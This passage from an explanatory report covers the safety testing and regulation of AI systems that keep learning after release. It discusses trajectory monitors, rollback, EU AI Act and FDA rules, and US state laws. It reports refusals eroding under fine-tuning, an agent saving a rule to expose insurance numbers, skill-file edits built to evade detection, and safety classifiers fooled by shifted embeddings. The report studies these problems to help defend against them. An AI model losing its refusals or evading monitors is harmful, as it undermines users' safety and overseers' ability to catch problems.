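Developers could save money by testing less after minor changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical systems, recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation when a system's core behaviour or its authority to act physically changes. However, it can be hard to tell which changes are minor. The news-filing update seemed minor but damaged answers on unrelated subjects.

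*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes testing how a system changes over time, because testing every step isn't feasible for systems that learn separately from each user. Before release, researchers would put many copies through long simulated histories. One copy of CodeBot might work with security researchers, and another with users who lie about their reasons. The researchers would pause the learning at intervals to test each copy's skills and refusals. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts whether a released copy is heading towards dangerous behaviour.

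This approach could warn developers before harm occurs, but tiny differences at the start can grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might find only the harmless ones. Simulations can reveal a danger in a single run, but they can't rule one out however many runs go well. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems whose learning is easier to predict, and pausing or reversing that learning when the forecasts become unreliable. They present this as a research programme and haven't yet shown that it works.

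**Logs and rollback.** Barez also proposes keeping detailed records of what a model learned after release, which help investigators find the cause of a problem. Saved weights let a developer undo the problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only once someone notices it. In the refusal example, a developer who noticed only after update 100 would have to return to update 5 to get within one point of the original, losing the 95 updates since. Records of what users taught the model may also contain private information.

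Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a part of the system that doesn't learn from users. Barez points out that current models have no such division. Adding a LoRA adapter doesn't create one, because the adapter also affects refusals.

Chan compares the aim to the philosopher W. V. Quine's "web of beliefs", in which people hold some core beliefs more firmly than others. She asks whether existing methods such as elastic weight consolidation could protect a model's core values. In the earlier safety experiments, elastic weight consolidation preserved refusals poorly when the model learned mathematics, which is a reason for caution. Fixing those values would also preserve any mistakes in them.

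Subramani and colleagues prefer agents to store what they learn as ordinary text, which people can read, edit and delete. A reviewer reading such text could have found the SEABench agent's rule about including full insurance numbers. But harmless-looking notes are harder to judge, and a reviewer might have approved all the saved coding strategies that weakened refusals in SE-Agent.

Software can help with the review. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a way to score edits to an agent's skill files (written instructions for particular tasks) by how they are likely to change its behaviour. The researchers validated it for only one trait, a tendency to seek data, on 63 public skills. They acknowledge that an attacker could use the method to write edits that escape detection.

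Relying on text instead of weight changes may also limit what an agent can learn. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that inventing new fields of knowledge would require changing a model's weights, because the model can't handle that much unfamiliar, interconnected material in its prompt. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* replies that an ordinary office job arguably doesn't require this kind of learning. But a method that improves a model's written instructions instead of its weights has not matched the performance of reinforcement learning.

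Barez compares monitoring a model's internal mechanisms to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced a model's refusals, a program could check those features after every batch of updates, perhaps catching a problem before the model began refusing less often. But existing methods map the mechanisms of a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to track them as the model learns.

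Simpler monitors classify a model's internal activations as safe or unsafe. Chan says they do this about as well as language models, using a fraction of the compute, but researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested a related kind of monitor, safety classifiers that take embeddings as input. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. When the researchers artificially shifted the embeddings by about 1% to 2%, the classifiers' balanced accuracy could fall to 50% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their average confidence stayed at 70% to 75%, so a developer who watched only confidence could miss the failure. The researchers recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and checking them on fresh labelled examples. This removes some of the savings that make internal monitoring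 attractive.

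## What do laws require of systems that change after release?

Whether a developer has to retest a model after an update depends mostly on what the system is for. Makers of medical devices and certain other products have to plan for later changes or go through a new assessment. The rules for general chatbots leave much more to the developer.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

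The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's rules, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" to such a system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the test. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it does one of two things:

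- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Under *Recital 128* (European Commission website), changes to the algorithm and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. Article 43(4) (myctrl.tools copy) also requires the technical documentation to describe them. A provider therefore can't rely on a general statement that its system will learn from users.

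CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a recruitment system on the latest 12 months of applications. The new version may treat some demographic groups slightly differently. Whether the company needs a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated this retraining and its effects. Providers therefore have a reason to define the first assessment broadly, although the exception does not cover changes outside that assessment's limits.

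The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a system misses ten of 100 pneumonia cases, and doctors catch only six of the ten. If the hospital's records then label the other four patients as healthy, and the system trains on those records, it learns to repeat its mistakes. Training only on diagnoses that a later test has confirmed would reduce the problem. The feedback rule doesn't mention forgetting, but a system that forgot how to recognise a disease could fail the Act's separate accuracy requirement.

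### When the high-risk rules start

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new starting dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit, education | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

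The Omnibus did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for planned learning. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

A high-risk system already on the market by the date these rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. It is unclear how much learning would bring an older system under the rules, because if it never went through an AI Act assessment, its provider has no assessed plan to rely on.

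### Updates to general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have separate obligations under the Act. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must also evaluate it and reduce its risks.

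The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a provider's later training of its own model as part of that model's life cycle, so an update doesn't create a new model in law. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue to assess the risks.

Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version. CERRE notes that this requires a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that becomes a provider this way has obligations only for its modification.

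The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how the change affects its safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics, for example, weakened its refusals but used far less than a thousandth of the compute of its original training.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to a rule on retesting. Companies that sign it agree to update their safety reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training. For their most capable models, they agree to update these reports at least every six months, with some exceptions.

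### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

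The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another and what they do together.

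The maker tests each new version on data kept separate from the training data. If the version misses a pass mark, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker must file a new submission for a change outside the plan if the ordinary rule would require one, and generally must also file one for a significant change to the plan itself.

The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that staff make by hand. It also allows for changes at a single hospital, where local patients or equipment may differ. A plan could therefore permit some learning during use. For example, a device might retrain every night on confirmed diagnoses if each new version had to pass fixed tests before doctors used it. A model that changed its weights after every patient, without a test in between, would be much harder to fit into a plan, because the maker has to say in advance what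 will change and how it will check the result.

### State laws and developers' own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

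SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the developer decides when a modification is large enough to need a report. The developer must follow its own framework, so the framework has some legal force, but a developer that sets a high threshold will have to report less often.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's approach and requires transparency reports for new and substantially modified models.

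Some developers had set more precise triggers before these laws existed. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (computation adjusted for gains from better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from the same year, aimed for new evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered smaller updates if they increased capability by an unexpectedly large amount. A developer can identify those updates only after some testing.

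The time-based triggers are the most useful for a system that learns continually, because they don't require anyone to notice a large change first. They mainly concern dangerous capabilities, though. A model could become less likely to refuse harmful requests without becoming more capable, and so might not set off a capability-based trigger. Developers can also rewrite these frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

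### One system under different rules

Suppose a company makes a model called Larch, which reads text and images. Every night, the company updates Larch's weights using the corrections users made that day.

The company first sells Larch as a medical device that flags possible pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays. At its first assessment, Larch finds 95% of pneumonia cases. The company's plan allows nightly retraining as long as Larch still finds at least 93% on a fixed set of X-rays and doesn't raise too many false alarms. If the EU's high-risk rules were already in force and the regulators accepted the plan, the main outcomes would be:

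| Change | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly update within the plan's limits | No new assessment | No new submission |
| An update that finds only 92% of cases | Outside the exception for planned learning | Not allowed under the plan |
| Larch also starts to diagnose tuberculosis | New assessment | New submission |

The plan's fixed limit would eventually stop a gradual decline in the overall detection rate. But if the plan has no separate test for X-rays from portable machines, Larch could get steadily worse on those without breaking any limit.

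The provider would still have to watch for such problems while the system is in use. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, monitoring after release is "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Monitoring can find a problem that the plan missed, but only after patients have been exposed to it.

Now suppose the company releases Larch as a general chatbot with no medical purpose. Larch would no longer be a high-risk system in the EU. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved baseline to compare later versions with. If Larch took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the systemic-risk duties would apply. Under the code of practice, the company could release about 180 nightly versions between six-month reports, unless a material change required an earlier update.

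In California, the company would have to decide whether any of those versions was substantially modified. It might be that no single night's update meets the company's definition. If the framework compares each version only with the one before, Larch could change a great deal over a year without a new transparency report. Comparing each version with the last one the company reported on would avoid this. Outsiders would have trouble checking in either case, since they can rarely tell exactly which version produced a response.

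A customer can also bring the chatbot back under the high-risk rules. If a retailer uses Larch to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to account for nightly changes it doesn't control. The retailer could ask for a fixed version of Larch. It could instead try to cover the updates in its first assessment, but it would need detailed information from Larch's maker to do so.

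### Do the rules add up small changes?

The FDA addresses this problem most directly. Its 2017 guidance on device changes tells makers to compare a modified device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, and to consider the combined effect of all changes since then.

The EU's exception for planned learning has a similar effect, because its limits are set at the first assessment. For unplanned changes, Article 3(23) refers to "a change" and has no explicit rule for adding up a series of changes. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require periodic checks on whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but adds that the benefit would have to be weighed against the extra work for companies. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

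Changes that each stay within a plan can still cause problems when systems depend on one another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second company's system uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. The first company retrains its system under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different, so the second system may give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

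For general-purpose models, adding up the compute used in updates wouldn't help much. If another company updated Larch every night, using one ten-thousandth of the original training compute each time, the total would take more than nine years to pass the one-third threshold. A rule based on Larch's behaviour, such as a limit on how far its refusal rate can fall after the last full safety test, could require action within days.
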